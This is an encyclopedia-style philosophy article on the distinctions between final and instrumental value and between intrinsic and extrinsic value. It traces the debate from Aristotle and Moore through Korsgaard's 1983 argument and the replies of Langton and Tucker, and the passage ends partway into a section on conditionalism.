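# Final and instrumental value, intrinsic and extrinsic value

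## Ends, means and intrinsic goodness before 1983

People want some things as ends and others only as means to those ends. Philosophers have used this distinction since ancient Greece, mainly to ask what a good life consists of and which outcomes make an action right. They have also distinguished the value a thing has because of what it is like in itself from the value it has because of its relations with other things. For most of that history they treated the two distinctions as one, under the name "intrinsic value", until Christine Korsgaard separated them in 1983.

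Suppose a woman with a bacterial chest infection takes an antibiotic, gets well, and goes for a walk along the river. She takes the antibiotic only because it will clear the infection, so it has instrumental value, the value a thing has as a means to something else. She walks for enjoyment, which needs no further result to justify it. The enjoyment has final value, the value a thing has as an end, for its own sake. She values health in both ways, since it is good to be well and a healthy person can also work and travel. The antibiotic is merely instrumental, because she values it only as a means.

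The other pair of terms concerns what a thing's value depends on. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its relations to anything else, such as being round. Being loved is an extrinsic property because it requires someone else. Intrinsic value depends only on a thing's intrinsic properties, while extrinsic value depends at least partly on its relations. The antibiotic's value is extrinsic because a tablet that helps a patient with a bacterial infection can be chemically identical to one that does nothing for a patient with a virus. The enjoyment of the walk is a typical candidate for intrinsic value, on the view that how it feels makes it good, wherever it happens and whatever comes of it.

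According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), philosophers have customarily treated "in itself", "for its own sake", "as such" and "in its own right" as synonyms. The entry follows tradition in using "intrinsic value" for what Korsgaard calls final value, but leaves open whether such value depends only on intrinsic properties.

### Valuing a thing and its being valuable

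Suppose the woman's infection turns out to be viral. She still values the tablets as a means to recovery, but they have no value as a means to it, because antibiotics do not clear viruses. Something can also be good for a person who does not value it. If a man neglects his health for years and gives it no thought, most people would say that his health was good for him all along. The same distinction applies to ends, at least on many theories, since a person may pursue for its own sake something that is not worth pursuing.

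The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Intrinsic Value*, a chapter of his book *Ethics* (1912), that calling an action right is not the same as saying that anyone feels, wills or thinks something about it. Evidence about attitudes is therefore never enough to prove an action right. He drew a similar conclusion about calling a thing intrinsically good. *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (Moore, 1922) describes a view on which "This is beautiful" merely reports the psychological fact that some person or group has, or under certain circumstances would have, a certain attitude to the thing, such as desiring it or being pleased with it. Moore called such predicates "subjective" and denied that goodness and beauty were among them.

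Thomas Hobbes held that a person's desire or aversion constitutes a thing's goodness or badness. Modern desire theories, as Hurka describes them in *Value Theory*, equate the good in a person's life with getting what that person desires. These theories still need the distinction between ends and means. People sometimes want money only because they expect it to make them happy, and then get the money without the happiness. A theory that counted this satisfied desire as good for them would imply that they had benefited when they hadn't, so Hurka finds it plausible that desire theories should count only desires for things as ends. Some theorists also replace a person's actual desires with those the person would have if fully informed and rational.

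Franz Brentano, C. D. Broad, W. D. Ross and A. C. Ewing proposed that a thing is good for its own sake when it is fitting to value it for its own sake. Brand Blanshard objected in 1961 that valuing the thing is fitting because the thing is good, not the other way round. Ewing's line of reply was that the thing's other features, such as its being pleasant, explain both facts. In a later thought experiment raised against the proposal, a demon threatens you with severe suffering unless you value him for his own sake. The threat gives you a good reason to value him in that way but does not make him any better. The case shows that someone can have a reason to value a thing as an end even if the thing is not good as an end, though philosophers still dispute whether this is the kind of reason that fittingness requires.

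### The regress argument

Someone might take an antibiotic to clear an infection, and want to clear the infection in order to be well. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle finds similar chains in the crafts, where bridle-making serves riding, riding serves military strategy, and strategy aims at victory. He argues that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain", so there must be something that we want for its own sake.

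Aristotle's version concerns what people choose and desire. A version about goodness appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where someone keeps asking why it is good to help others in need. It is good because it satisfies their needs, and that is good because it brings them pleasure. Asked what is good about pleasure, one may answer that it just is good. In general terms the argument runs like this:

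1. A is good because of its relation to B, and B is good because of its relation to C.
2. If everything in the chain took its goodness from the next thing along, nothing in the chain would account for there being any goodness at all.
3. So something in the chain is good without taking its goodness from anything else.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. A chain might never reach a last member, or it might turn back on itself, as when someone works in order to rest and rests in order to work. The argument works only if neither kind of chain could explain why anything in it is good, which a determined opponent could deny.

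Even if we grant the conclusion, it shows only that every chain has an end, not that all chains have the same end. When Aristotle returns to the topic, he allows that there may be several ends achievable by action, before he argues that happiness is the chief one. The argument also leaves room to explain why the last member of a chain is good. A pleasant experience may be good because it is pleasant, and its pleasantness is a feature of the experience, not a further good from which it derives its goodness. The three steps do not require such features to be intrinsic, so the regress argument, if it works, establishes final value but needs another premise to establish intrinsic value.

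The goodness at the end of a chain can be of different kinds. Someone asked why exercise is good may say that it promotes health, and that being healthy just is a good way to be. This could mean that health is good for the person who has it. One can accept that health is good for a villain and still think it morally bad that the villain flourishes. The encyclopedia sets such "prudential" goodness aside and reserves "intrinsic value" for a distinctively moral kind.

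Aristotle also grades ends by how final they are. We choose wealth, flutes and instruments in general for the sake of something else. We choose honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues for themselves, since we would still choose them if nothing resulted from them, but also for the sake of happiness. We always choose happiness for itself and never for the sake of anything else, so he calls it final without qualification. For Aristotle, an end can also be useful. He counts intelligence, sight and certain pleasures as good in themselves even if we pursue them for other reasons too.

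### Plato's three kinds of goods

In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, the speaker Glaucon sorts goods into three classes. The first includes harmless pleasures, which we welcome for their own sakes although nothing follows from them. The second includes knowledge, sight and health, which we desire both for themselves and for their results. The third includes physical training, caring for the sick, practising medicine and making money, which do us good but which we find disagreeable and would choose only for what they bring. The woman's walk belongs to the first class, her health to the second and her antibiotic to the third.

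Socrates puts justice among the goods that people desire both for their own sake and for their results, and he calls this the highest class. Aristotle instead ranks goods by how final they are, and the most final good is the one that nobody chooses for the sake of anything else. Their rankings differ because Socrates is answering Glaucon's question about what kind of good justice is, and two reasons for wanting something are better than one, while Aristotle is looking for where the chain of reasons stops.

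McAleer, in *A Fresh Start*, a commentary on Book II, distinguishes means from parts to answer the objection that every good in Glaucon's scheme is a means because pleasures too make a life go better. Driving to the golf course is a means to playing a round of golf, whereas putting is part of playing it. Similarly, enjoying a sunset is part of a good life rather than a means to it. McAleer calls such goods "intrinsic", meaning that people value them for their own sake. He adds that the same activity can be an end for one person and merely instrumental for another. Some people love running, while others put up with it for the sake of their health, and neither group is making a mistake.

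According to Glaucon, most people put justice in the troublesome class, as something to practise for the rewards and the reputation. To test this view, he separates justice from its usual results. He imagines a perfectly just man whom everyone believes to be unjust, and who is scourged, racked and finally impaled for it. He compares this man with a perfectly unjust one who has a spotless reputation, grows rich and marries as he pleases. If the just man is still the happier of the two, the value of justice cannot lie in its rewards. The just man loses the usual results of being just but still lives among his fellow citizens, so the test does not remove any value that justice has through his relations to them.

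### Moore's isolation test and the thesis of 1922

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued that nobody can break the concept of intrinsic goodness down into simpler concepts, as one can break "vixen" down into "female" and "fox". He proposed instead that we ask which things we would judge to be good if they existed by themselves, "in absolute isolation". A universe containing only an antibiotic tablet seems to contain nothing good, but many people would judge that a universe containing only a moment of someone's enjoyment contains at least some good. Someone who judged only pleasure to be good in isolation would be a hedonist. Moore found hedonism incredible because it implies that a world containing only pleasure is better than one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities.

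The book had great influence, and Moore stated its views with unusual force. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) calls its reputation as a revolutionary work "somewhat overstated", since Henry Sidgwick, Hastings Rashdall, Brentano and J. M. E. McTaggart had held similar views.

He came back to the word "intrinsic" in the 1922 paper. To call a kind of value intrinsic, Moore wrote, means that whether and how far a thing has it "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". Two claims follow. One and the same thing cannot have such value in one set of circumstances and lack it, or have less of it, in another. And anything exactly like that thing must have the same value to the same degree. Both claims fit into one formula. Write V(x, c) for the amount of the value that a thing x has in circumstances c. The value is intrinsic if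 and only if, for all possible things x and y and all possible circumstances c and c′,

if x and y have the same intrinsic nature, then V(x, c) = V(y, c′).

Moore counted universes with different causal laws as "possible" here, so exactly similar things must have the same value even in those universes. Requiring only that no two exactly similar things ever do differ in value would be too weak, because the condition would hold trivially if everything valuable happened to be unique. Requiring only that the laws of nature prevent a difference would also let in a merely subjective predicate, since there might be a law by which anything exactly like a given beautiful object arouses the same feeling in everyone who sees it. Moore compared intrinsic value to the colour of a yellow patch, since any patch exactly like it would be yellow in any universe. Having a red ring around it, by contrast, does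 not depend on a patch's intrinsic nature, because an exactly similar patch may have no ring. Moore admitted that he could not say what sort of necessity his condition involved, since he did not see how to derive it from the laws of logic.

The definition separates intrinsic value from objective value. If "better" meant "better fitted to survive", whether one type of human being was better than another would be an objective matter, independent of anyone's feelings. It would not be an intrinsic matter, because the other type might survive in a different environment. Moore thought that those who defend the objectivity of goodness would reject this theory as firmly as they reject subjectivism, and that they really wanted to defend the view that goodness is intrinsic.

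He added that goodness is not itself an intrinsic property, although it depends only on a thing's intrinsic properties. A complete description of a thing would have to list all its intrinsic properties but could leave out its value.

Moore's test and his definition show how "for its own sake" and "in itself" came to look like the same idea. In 1903 he contrasted intrinsic value with value as a means, which is the contrast between ends and means. In 1922 he defined intrinsic value by what it depends on. The isolation test connects the two. Isolating a thing removes its effects, and with them its instrumental value, but it also removes its history, its rarity, its place in somebody's life and every other relation it has. Any value that remains is both final and intrinsic. But something worth valuing for its own sake partly because of its history would fail the test, just as the tablet does.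 The test therefore cannot be evidence that final value depends only on intrinsic properties, because using it to find out what has final value already assumes this.

### Organic unities

Moore's principle of organic unities could explain why some things seem to be worth more in one setting than in another, even if intrinsic value never varies with circumstances. According to the principle, nobody should assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. For example, Moore held that the consciousness of a beautiful object has great intrinsic value, although consciousness as such and a beautiful object that nobody perceives each have little.

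Ross supplied a case in which the arithmetic is easy to follow. Take two people, one morally good and one bad, and two conditions, happiness and unhappiness. In one world the good person is happy and the bad person unhappy; in the other it is the reverse. Adding up the parts gives the same total for both worlds:

V(goodness) + V(badness) + V(happiness) + V(unhappiness).

Ross compared two worlds with equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain, and judged the one in which the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable to be better. If he was right, the difference in value must lie in how the parts are combined. Brentano's remarks on malicious pleasure suggest the same conclusion. He held that pleasure as such is good, but condemned taking pleasure in another's misfortune.

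Anyone who holds that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts has to say which parts count, as well as explain away cases like Ross's. Suppose a whole consists of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, and so is worth 60. The pairs of goods are also parts of the whole, worth 30, 40 and 50, and counting them as well would give a total of 180.

The principle lets Moore say that when a thing appears to gain value from its surroundings, its own value is unchanged and the extra value belongs to the larger whole. The claim that pleasure is good only when the person who feels it is virtuous makes the value of pleasure conditional on virtue. The classic contrast is Kant's good will, which he called "good without qualification". Hurka explains that on the strict definition of "intrinsic", the goodness of a virtuous person's pleasure is not intrinsic, because it depends on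 the pleasure's relation to virtue. On a looser definition, a state's intrinsic goodness is whatever share of the world's goodness is located in that state, and it may depend on anything. Hurka adopts the looser definition and thinks the choice has no substantive implications, since any claim philosophers can make with one definition they can also make with the other. A follower of Moore can restate the claim about pleasure by giving the value to a whole, a virtuous person's being pleased. Whether such restatements always put the value in the right place is harder to settle, and it became one of the main questions after 1983.

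### Extrinsic value without usefulness

Instruments are the standard example of things with extrinsic value, and many philosophers have written as though they were the only kind. In 1998, Ben Bradley gave the counterexample of a medical test result showing that a patient is healthy. If the patient's health is good, it is natural to call the result good too, even though it did nothing to make the patient healthy. Its value comes from the health it indicates.

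C. I. Lewis had described another kind in 1946. If appreciating the beauty of the *Mona Lisa* is good for its own sake, then the painting has value because of the experience it can give. Lewis called this "inherent value". The name is unfortunate because it suggests a value contained in the canvas, whereas Lewis's inherent value is extrinsic. It differs from ordinary usefulness in that the painting would keep it even if nobody ever looked. An opportunity can be good in a similar way. Someone who lends a house to a struggling artist for a year gives him the chance to paint masterpieces, and the loan may have been good even if he wastes the year.

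Philosophers also disagree about what counts as instrumentally good. If a treatment cures a disease but causes pain, some call it both instrumentally good and instrumentally bad, while others consider only the balance of its effects. An aspirin may stop a headache without producing anything positively good, so those who call it instrumentally good are counting what it prevents as well as what it causes.

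All these values derive from something else, so they add nothing to the total value. If someone replaces a long series of steps with a shorter route to the same good result, the world loses several instrumentally valuable things but is no worse. Like the antibiotic, the test result and the painting are each good because of something else that is or would be good. They show that a thing can have extrinsic value without being a means, but not that extrinsic value can be final.

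### Doubts about a fixed list of ends

Philosophers who accept final value usually ask which things have it, and some have answered with lists. William Frankena's 1973 list is among the longest. It includes life, consciousness, activity, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and a good reputation, among many other things. He called these things intrinsically good, in the traditional sense of good for their own sake.

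Half a century earlier, the American pragmatist John Dewey had argued that it is a mistake to look for a timeless list of things to pursue or avoid for their own sakes. The world keeps changing, he said, so the solution to one problem becomes the source of the next, and what is an end in one context is a means in another. In 1965 Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that all value is extrinsic. He rejected the regress argument, which holds that a thing can have extrinsic value only if something else has intrinsic value. He also called the concept of intrinsic value "inapplicable" because, even if something had such value, nobody could know it, so it could play no part in reasoning about what to do.

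The standard reply to Dewey is that a thing can have both kinds of value, as Plato already allowed with his class of goods like health. Perhaps everything good for its own sake is also good for something else, but that would be no reason to think that nothing is good for its own sake. This reply seems right as far as it goes, since health can have final value even if people treat it as an end on one occasion and as a means on another. Dewey's complaint about the list is harder to answer. If a thing's final value can change with circumstances, any timeless list will be wrong, however carefully compiled. Moore's definition rules out such changes in intrinsic value, but this answers the complaint only if final value is always intrinsic.

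Beardsley would say that the reply misses his point, since he denied that anything has intrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a second answer, that a thing might have intrinsic value even if nobody could know it did, and that something could have such value even if nothing does. This is enough to defend the concept against the charge that it makes no sense, but it does little to help a person decide what to pursue, because a value that nobody could recognise could not guide the decision.

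## Korsgaard's argument that there are two distinctions

Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that some things are worth wanting for their own sake because of their relations to other things. Such things would fail Moore's isolation test. She thought the usual contrast between "intrinsic" and "instrumental" goods hides them because it takes one term from each of two different distinctions.

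The article, which Korsgaard (1996) reprinted in her collection *Creating the Kingdom of Ends*, concerns the kind of goodness that makes something worth choosing. In its opening pages, she set aside the rightness of actions and the moral worth of people's characters. She also distinguished calling a thing good of its kind, as a sharp knife is a good knife, from calling it a good kind of thing, as when people say that friendship, books or health are good.

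### The steps of the argument

Pakaluk (2007), in *Distinguished Distinctions*, a blog post about whether ancient philosophers drew the same two distinctions, quotes her central passage at length. Together with her examples it gives this argument:

1. People value some things for their own sake and other things for the sake of something else. The distinction between ends and means is a distinction between these ways of valuing.
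2. Some good things have their goodness in themselves, and others get it from another source. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns this source.
3. To say that a thing has its goodness in itself is therefore not, by definition, to say that anyone values it for its own sake.
4. So the opposite of "intrinsic" is "extrinsic", and the opposite of "instrumental" is "final".
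5. Nothing in these definitions rules out a thing that people value as an end and that gets its goodness from another source.
6. Some things, such as happiness and certain luxuries, plausibly fit that description.

The first five steps show only that an extrinsically good end is not a contradiction in terms. Two descriptions can differ in meaning and still apply to the same things, as "triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" do. Moore could therefore accept the first five steps and reject the sixth. Korsgaard read him as keeping the two distinctions apart and disagreeing with Kant about whether there are any extrinsically good ends.

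Korsgaard's wording also creates a mismatch. She defined ends and means by how people value things, but intrinsic and extrinsic goodness by how things are valuable. Pakaluk took this as a sign of a mistake. In *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007), Rae Langton proposed fixing the mismatch by treating being instrumental as a way of having value too, since penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anybody valued it as an instrument. She counts instrumental value, which a thing has because of its effects, as one kind of extrinsic value. She also argues that people can value things extrinsically. For example, a man called Rudolph may value his wedding ring for its association with his marriage, and not for its own sake or for anything it does.

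Other philosophers removed the mismatch by using "final" for a kind of value as well as for a way of valuing. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) say that a thing has final value if it is valuable as an end. They state the thesis they share with Korsgaard as "There are final values that are not intrinsic." This version is entirely about what is valuable, so evidence about what people want can't establish it alone.

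### What follows from merging the distinctions

Korsgaard thought that philosophers who merge the two distinctions face a problem, and that the problem depends on which distinction they define in terms of the other. If they define intrinsic goods as whatever people value as ends, then a miser's coins are intrinsically good, because he values them for their own sake. This makes goodness too subjective, because nobody could be wrong about what to value as an end.

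Suppose instead that they begin with intrinsic goodness and count only the things that have it as good ends. Then whether an end is good can't depend on anyone's taking an interest in it, which Korsgaard found mysterious. It also has an odd result for things that are good because people enjoy them. Take a string quartet:

1. The quartet is good because listeners enjoy it.
2. So its goodness is extrinsic.
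3. If all extrinsic goods are instrumental goods, the quartet is good only as a means.
4. The end to which it is a means must be the listeners' pleasure.

A listener absorbed in the quartet would hardly recognise this description. Her attention is on the music, and she might well refuse a pill that gave her the same amount of pleasure in silence.

But a philosopher can also identify final value with intrinsic value and reject the third step's assumption that everything extrinsically good is a means. The medical test result that shows a patient to be healthy is extrinsically good without being a means. An anonymous commenter on Pakaluk's post pointed out that followers of Moore commonly take this position. They define a thing as instrumentally good if it in fact brings about something good, whether or not anybody values it, and treat this as one kind of extrinsic goodness among others. A follower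 of Moore can also attribute the value to the listener's enjoyment of the quartet, taken as a whole. The quartet is then part of something good, as putting is part of a round of golf, rather than a tool for producing it.

Pakaluk suggested reading "good" as "correctly valued", which is close to Brentano's proposal. On this reading, the miser's coins would not be good as ends, because valuing them for their own sake is presumably a mistake. But the reading does not commit us to Moore's view, because it leaves open whether the correctness of valuing something depends only on its intrinsic properties.

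Korsgaard's dilemma is therefore weaker than it appears. Her position still has an advantage over the Moorean alternatives, which locate the final value in the listener's experience rather than in the quartet. Anyone who believes that the quartet is worth caring about for its own sake, but would be worth nothing if nobody could enjoy it, needs both distinctions, because the quartet's value would then be final but extrinsic.

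### The four combinations

Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations:

| | Its goodness is in the thing itself (intrinsic) | Its goodness comes from another source (extrinsic) |
|---|---|---|
| **People value it as an end (final)** | a good will, for Kant; the enjoyment of beauty, for Moore | happiness, for Kant; a mink coat; an enamelled frying pan |
| **People value it as a means (instrumental)** | a person whom a schemer treats merely as a tool | an antibiotic; a plastic parka |

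In 1983 Korsgaard agreed with Moore and Kant that some ends are intrinsically good and some means are extrinsically good. Unlike Moore, she also held that some ends are extrinsically good, and she argued that Kant held this too.

Langton's example of the schemer's victim belongs in the table if the rows describe how people value things, as Korsgaard words it. The cell for intrinsic and instrumental value then includes anyone whom somebody uses as a mere tool. Kant would agree that people use each other this way, and he condemned it. If the rows instead describe kinds of value, that cell is empty, because a thing's instrumental value depends on its effects and so can't be intrinsic. Moore could say that a friend's affection is both intrinsically good and useful, but its usefulness would be a separate, extrinsic value.

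### The coat and the frying pan

Korsgaard's best-known example of an extrinsically good end is a mink coat. She calls a coat "essentially instrumental" because people would have no interest in coats if they did not feel the cold. Yet people who want a mink coat would not exchange it for a plastic parka, even if the parka is warmer. Someone might list the coat among the things he has always wanted, next to travel and peace of mind. But she thinks it would be absurd to call the coat intrinsically valuable, since its value depends on a complicated set of physiological, economic and symbolic conditions. Tucker quotes these passages in full in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*.

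Korsgaard says something similar about handsome china and "gorgeously enameled frying pans". In a later article, *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* (1986), she writes that when something made for use is also beautiful, interesting or pleasant, people may choose it as an end "under the condition of its utility". A cook may love a pan for its deep blue enamel, though nobody would make or want such a pan if people did not fry food. The enamel is her reason for wanting the pan, but the pan is worth wanting only if it is useful.

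The buyer's refusal to swap the mink for a parka shows that he wants more than warmth, but not that he values the mink for its own sake. He may want to impress his neighbours, in which case the coat is still a means. A stricter test would offer him a substitute that was equally warm, soft, impressive and pleasant to own. If he still wanted the mink, it would be hard to say what further end he wanted it for.

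Tucker argues that the coat can't have final value whatever the buyer prefers:

1. If the coat has final value, this is partly because it is useful for keeping out the cold.
2. It is useful only because something else is good, such as being warm.
3. So, since "because" is transitive, the coat's final value derives from the value of something else.
4. But final value never derives from the value of something else.

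He concludes that the coat has sentimental value, which is value for a particular person because of that person's feelings. Korsgaard's remark about utility suggests the reply that usefulness is only a condition of the coat's final value, not what that value consists in. But Tucker uses "because" for anything that even partly explains a thing's value, and a condition might count as part of the explanation. On that broad reading, though, the fourth step rules out every end whose goodness is conditional on the value of something else, including happiness as Kant understood it. The step then looks more like a denial of Korsgaard's view than an objection to it.

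Tucker's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that Korsgaard infers that the coat is valuable as an end from the fact that people value it as an end. By the same reasoning, a thing that some people love and others hate would be both good and bad as an end. The example therefore needs an account of how valuing a thing could make it good, and Korsgaard found hers in Kant.

### Happiness on condition of a good will

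Kant opens the first section of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* by claiming that nothing is "good without limitation" except a good will. By a good will he meant, roughly, the will of a person committed to doing what is right because it is right. Intelligence, courage and perseverance are good for many purposes, but they can do great harm in someone whose will is bad. Steady nerves, for example, make a burglar more dangerous. Kant says the same about power, wealth, honour, health and even happiness.

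The good will is different because its goodness is unconditional. Kant compared it to a jewel that shines by itself, and held that its usefulness or fruitlessness neither adds to its worth nor takes away from it.

A retired nurse who has been honest all her life and a retired fraudster who lives comfortably on his victims' savings both value happiness as an end. On Kant's view, her happiness is good but his is not, even if he sincerely wants it for its own sake. Kant wrote that an impartial spectator could take no delight in the uninterrupted prosperity of someone with no trace of a good will. Happiness is therefore a good end only conditionally, even though everybody pursues it as an end. In a passage that Pakaluk quotes, Korsgaard adds that a person's happiness is good "to the extent of his or her virtue". For this reason, Kant identified the highest good with virtue together with happiness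 in proportion to it.

Eric Brown, commenting on the same post, found a much earlier example in the Stoics. They held that health is valuable as an end, even though it makes no difference to whether a person's life succeeds. He thinks their ethics makes no sense unless final value can be conditional.

### Moore and Kant on the goodness of ends

Moore and Kant could agree that the fraudster's flourishing is worse than the nurse's, but they would explain this differently. By Moore's definition, any intrinsic value that a happy feeling has must be the same in both people, so he would have to find the difference in the wholes to which the feelings belong. Kant would say that the fraudster's happiness is not good.

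For Korsgaard, the deeper disagreement is about how goodness is connected to human interests. Her 1986 article compares three theories. Subjectivists say that things are good because people desire or enjoy them. This explains why good things matter to us, but it also seems to make malicious pleasures good and to imply that nobody can fail to want what is good. Moore's objectivism avoids both results by making intrinsic goodness independent of anyone's desires. In her view, however, it then begins to look like an accident that people are able to care about good things. Moore also thought that we know what is intrinsically good only by intuition, so we have no argument to offer someone whose intuitions differ.

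Korsgaard calls the alternative she finds in Kant "rationalist". On this account, something is good if there is a sufficient practical reason to bring it about. The reason usually begins with a need or a desire, as it does for the subjectivist, but a desire is not always a sufficient reason. People want bad things when they act on insufficient reasons, and fail to want good things when sufficient reasons do not motivate them.

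Korsgaard's rationalist holds that a sufficient reason must positively justify each conditional good, considered separately, so the absence of objections is not enough. A subjectivist can object to someone pursuing a malicious pleasure because of the pain it causes other people, but would then treat any desire as a good enough reason so long as nothing outweighs it.

### How rational choice could confer value

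An end justifies the means to it, but an end that is good only conditionally needs a justification too. Aristotle's chain of means stops at something that a person wants for its own sake, whereas Korsgaard's regress continues, because one can still ask under what conditions that end is worth having. Her regress stops only at something unconditionally good, which she takes to be the source of the value of everything else. She argues that this must be so if anyone is ever to justify an end completely, though a sceptic could reply that nobody ever does.

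This gave Korsgaard a new way to read Aristotle, who ranked highest the end that nobody pursues for the sake of anything else. Taken at face value, she says, his view is absurd, since being useless doesn't make something more valuable. She proposes that his three grades are means, conditional ends and an unconditional end. People value conditional ends for their own sake, given that they are already living human lives. The unconditional end is what makes a human life worth choosing. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle reports that Anaxagoras, when asked why a person would choose to be born, answered that it would be to apprehend the heavens and the order of the universe. On this reading, contemplation is the source of value for Aristotle, as the good will is for Kant, although Kant explicitly denied that contemplation could be that source.

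Korsgaard's Kantian argument for the worth of persons starts from the same idea. With the premises about conditional goodness filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Most ends are good only because of people's needs and interests, and not in themselves.
2. A person who regards her own choice as rational must regard her end as good.
3. Since the end is not good in itself, she must think that her rational choice confers goodness on it.
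4. She therefore credits her capacity for rational choice with the power to make things good, and credits herself with intrinsic worth for having it.
5. Other people have the same capacity, so she must credit them with the same power and the same worth.

On this view, a mink coat can be good as an end because somebody has rationally chosen it as one. Wanting it is not enough, which partly answers Tucker's complaint about moving from "valued" to "valuable".

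Critics of Korsgaard have also doubted that desires from outside reason could bear on what a rational agent should do. Pendlebury replies on the Kantian's behalf in *The Kantian's Desire* that reason can make a desire important in deliberation even if reason did not produce it. This makes it easier to see how choosing could add something to wanting, but a desire can rightly count in someone's deliberation without making its object good.

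In 1983, Korsgaard leaned towards the view that human beings simply have intrinsic value. By the later 1990s, she thought that they confer value on themselves too, so that nothing has final value unconditionally. In *Natural History of the Good Selections*, part of a book manuscript, Korsgaard (2025) argues that everything good must be good for someone, and that this explains why it is good. Moore rejected the idea of goodness for a particular person.

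### Langton on conditional and conferred value

Langton accepts that happiness is only conditionally good for Kant, but denies that choosers therefore confer its value. She distinguishes three ways in which the goodness of happiness might depend on a good will. Happiness might be useful for doing one's duty, people with a good will might deserve it, or it might be good because they choose it. All three would make happiness a conditional good, but only the third would make its value conferred. Kant's texts mostly support the second, since he describes virtue as the worthiness to be happy. On that reading, the nurse deserves her happiness whether or not anyone's choice has made it good.

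Langton also argues that conferred value is not objective. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. An umpire who calls a player out is trying to get the facts right, whereas a boss who tells an employee that she is out makes it true by saying so. On Korsgaard's account, rational choosers are like the boss. Korsgaard called a conditional good "objectively" good whenever its conditions hold. Langton objects that this would make almost any value objective. If strawberry ice cream were good only when I like it, for example, it would count as objectively good as long as I did.

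Langton's test case is Maria von Herbert, a young student of Kant's work who wrote to him in 1791 and 1793. She described feeling empty and attracted to nothing, and she had come to think of herself as superfluous. Most people would say that happiness would be good for her even if she does not want it. According to Langton, Korsgaard has to say that happiness has no value for Maria unless she values it. If human beings also confer their own value on themselves, then Maria has none. Langton thinks Kant would have told her that no one can lose the dignity of a person by failing to value herself.

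Korsgaard's account of reasons gives her a good reply to Langton about happiness. In 1986 she wrote that people sometimes fail to want what is good because reasons available to them do not move them. So Maria could have a sufficient reason to pursue happiness without being moved by it, and happiness would then be good for her. This reply works if "rational choice" means the choice that reasons support rather than the choice someone actually makes. But Langton could then ask what makes those reasons sufficient. If they are sufficient because happiness is worth having, its value seems to come before the choice.

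A defender of Korsgaard can point out that desert explains why the nurse's happiness is good and the fraudster's is not, but not why happiness, unlike a pile of gravel, is a suitable thing to deserve. The obvious explanation is that people care about being happy. That would bring human interests back into the account, though as a reason why happiness is worth having rather than as an act of choice that makes it worth having.

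Langton finds gaps at almost every step of Korsgaard's argument for the worth of persons. I could think my action rational without thinking its end good. I could also think the end good without supposing that my choice made it so, or claim the power to confer value while denying it to others. The source of a good thing need not be good either, since chicken manure produces good roses. Allen Wood, another interpreter of Kant, warns against confusing the source of a thing's existence with the source of its value. He argues that when we treat someone's recommendations as authoritative, we already respect that person's authority. This is a plausible answer to the manure example, but Langton notes that it suits Wood better than Korsgaard, because Wood thinks choosers respond to value that exists independently of their choosing.

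### Conditional value as a third distinction

In 1983 Korsgaard used "unconditional" and "intrinsic" interchangeably. Langton argues that the two differ, using Korsgaard's own later view of persons as a counterexample. If a woman confers value on herself, her value is conditional, because she would lack it if she did not confer it. But the relation holds between her and herself, so she could have this value even if nothing else existed, and it would pass Moore's isolation test for intrinsic value. Being self-deceived and being three-legged likewise involve relations within a single thing and require nothing outside it.

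Pleasure is a less exotic example. Suppose a pleasure is good only if it is not pleasure in someone's suffering. If what a pleasure is about is part of its intrinsic nature, this condition concerns the pleasure itself, so the pleasure's value is both conditional and intrinsic.

Conditions of value also differ from sources of value. Langton takes an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who points out that some jokes are funny only when the person they make fun of is in the room, but that person is not what makes them funny. Happiness might likewise be good because of what being happy is like, but only when the happy person has a good will. Its value would then be intrinsic by Korsgaard's definition, which says that intrinsic goodness has its source in the thing itself. By Moore's formula it would be extrinsic, because exactly similar happiness would have value in the nurse's life and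 none in the fraudster's. Korsgaard did not have to choose between the two because she called the good will both the "source and condition" of all other goodness.

Korsgaard's argument that some ends are extrinsically good still holds after the correction. The conditions that make a mink coat valuable lie outside the coat, so its value is both conditional and, by Moore's formula, extrinsic. She could also restate her second distinction as one between unconditional and conditional goods, which is the distinction her regress argument depends on. In 1986 she had already separated the unconditionally good from the intrinsically good, on the ground that philosophers can argue about what is unconditionally good, whereas Moore relied on intuition. But she did not yet allow that a value could be both conditional and intrinsic.

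*Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a blog post, accepts Korsgaard's two distinctions and adds another, between things we are ultimately concerned for and things we are not. For example, a father may value his daughter's happiness as an end, but he is ultimately concerned for her rather than for her happiness.

Separating conditional from extrinsic value matters most for persons. Korsgaard's later view had seemed to imply that people have intrinsic value because they have extrinsic value, which sounds like a contradiction. Langton removes the apparent contradiction by classifying the value that people confer on themselves as conditional but intrinsic. She does not think this rescues Korsgaard's reading of Kant, because Kant held that a person's worth is unconditional, and value that people confer on themselves is conditional on their conferring it.

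## Things valued for their own sake because of their relations or their use

Korsgaard held that a mink coat can be good as an end because somebody has rationally chosen it, which would give its goodness a source outside the coat. *A Distinction in Value* argues that an outside source is not enough to make the goodness extrinsic. Whether a chess move is legal depends on the move and the position on the board, even though such moves are legal only because of conventions outside both. People's choices might similarly confer value on coats. If someone chooses a coat for its softness, the choice may explain why softness counts in its favour, but what is good about the coat is its softness. Its value then depends on what the coat itself is like, which makes the value intrinsic.

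A better example would be something that people value for its own sake because of a relation, so that they would mention the relation if asked what is good about it. Philosophers call the view that final value can depend on relations "conditionalism". Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill offered examples in 1992, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen added others in 1999.

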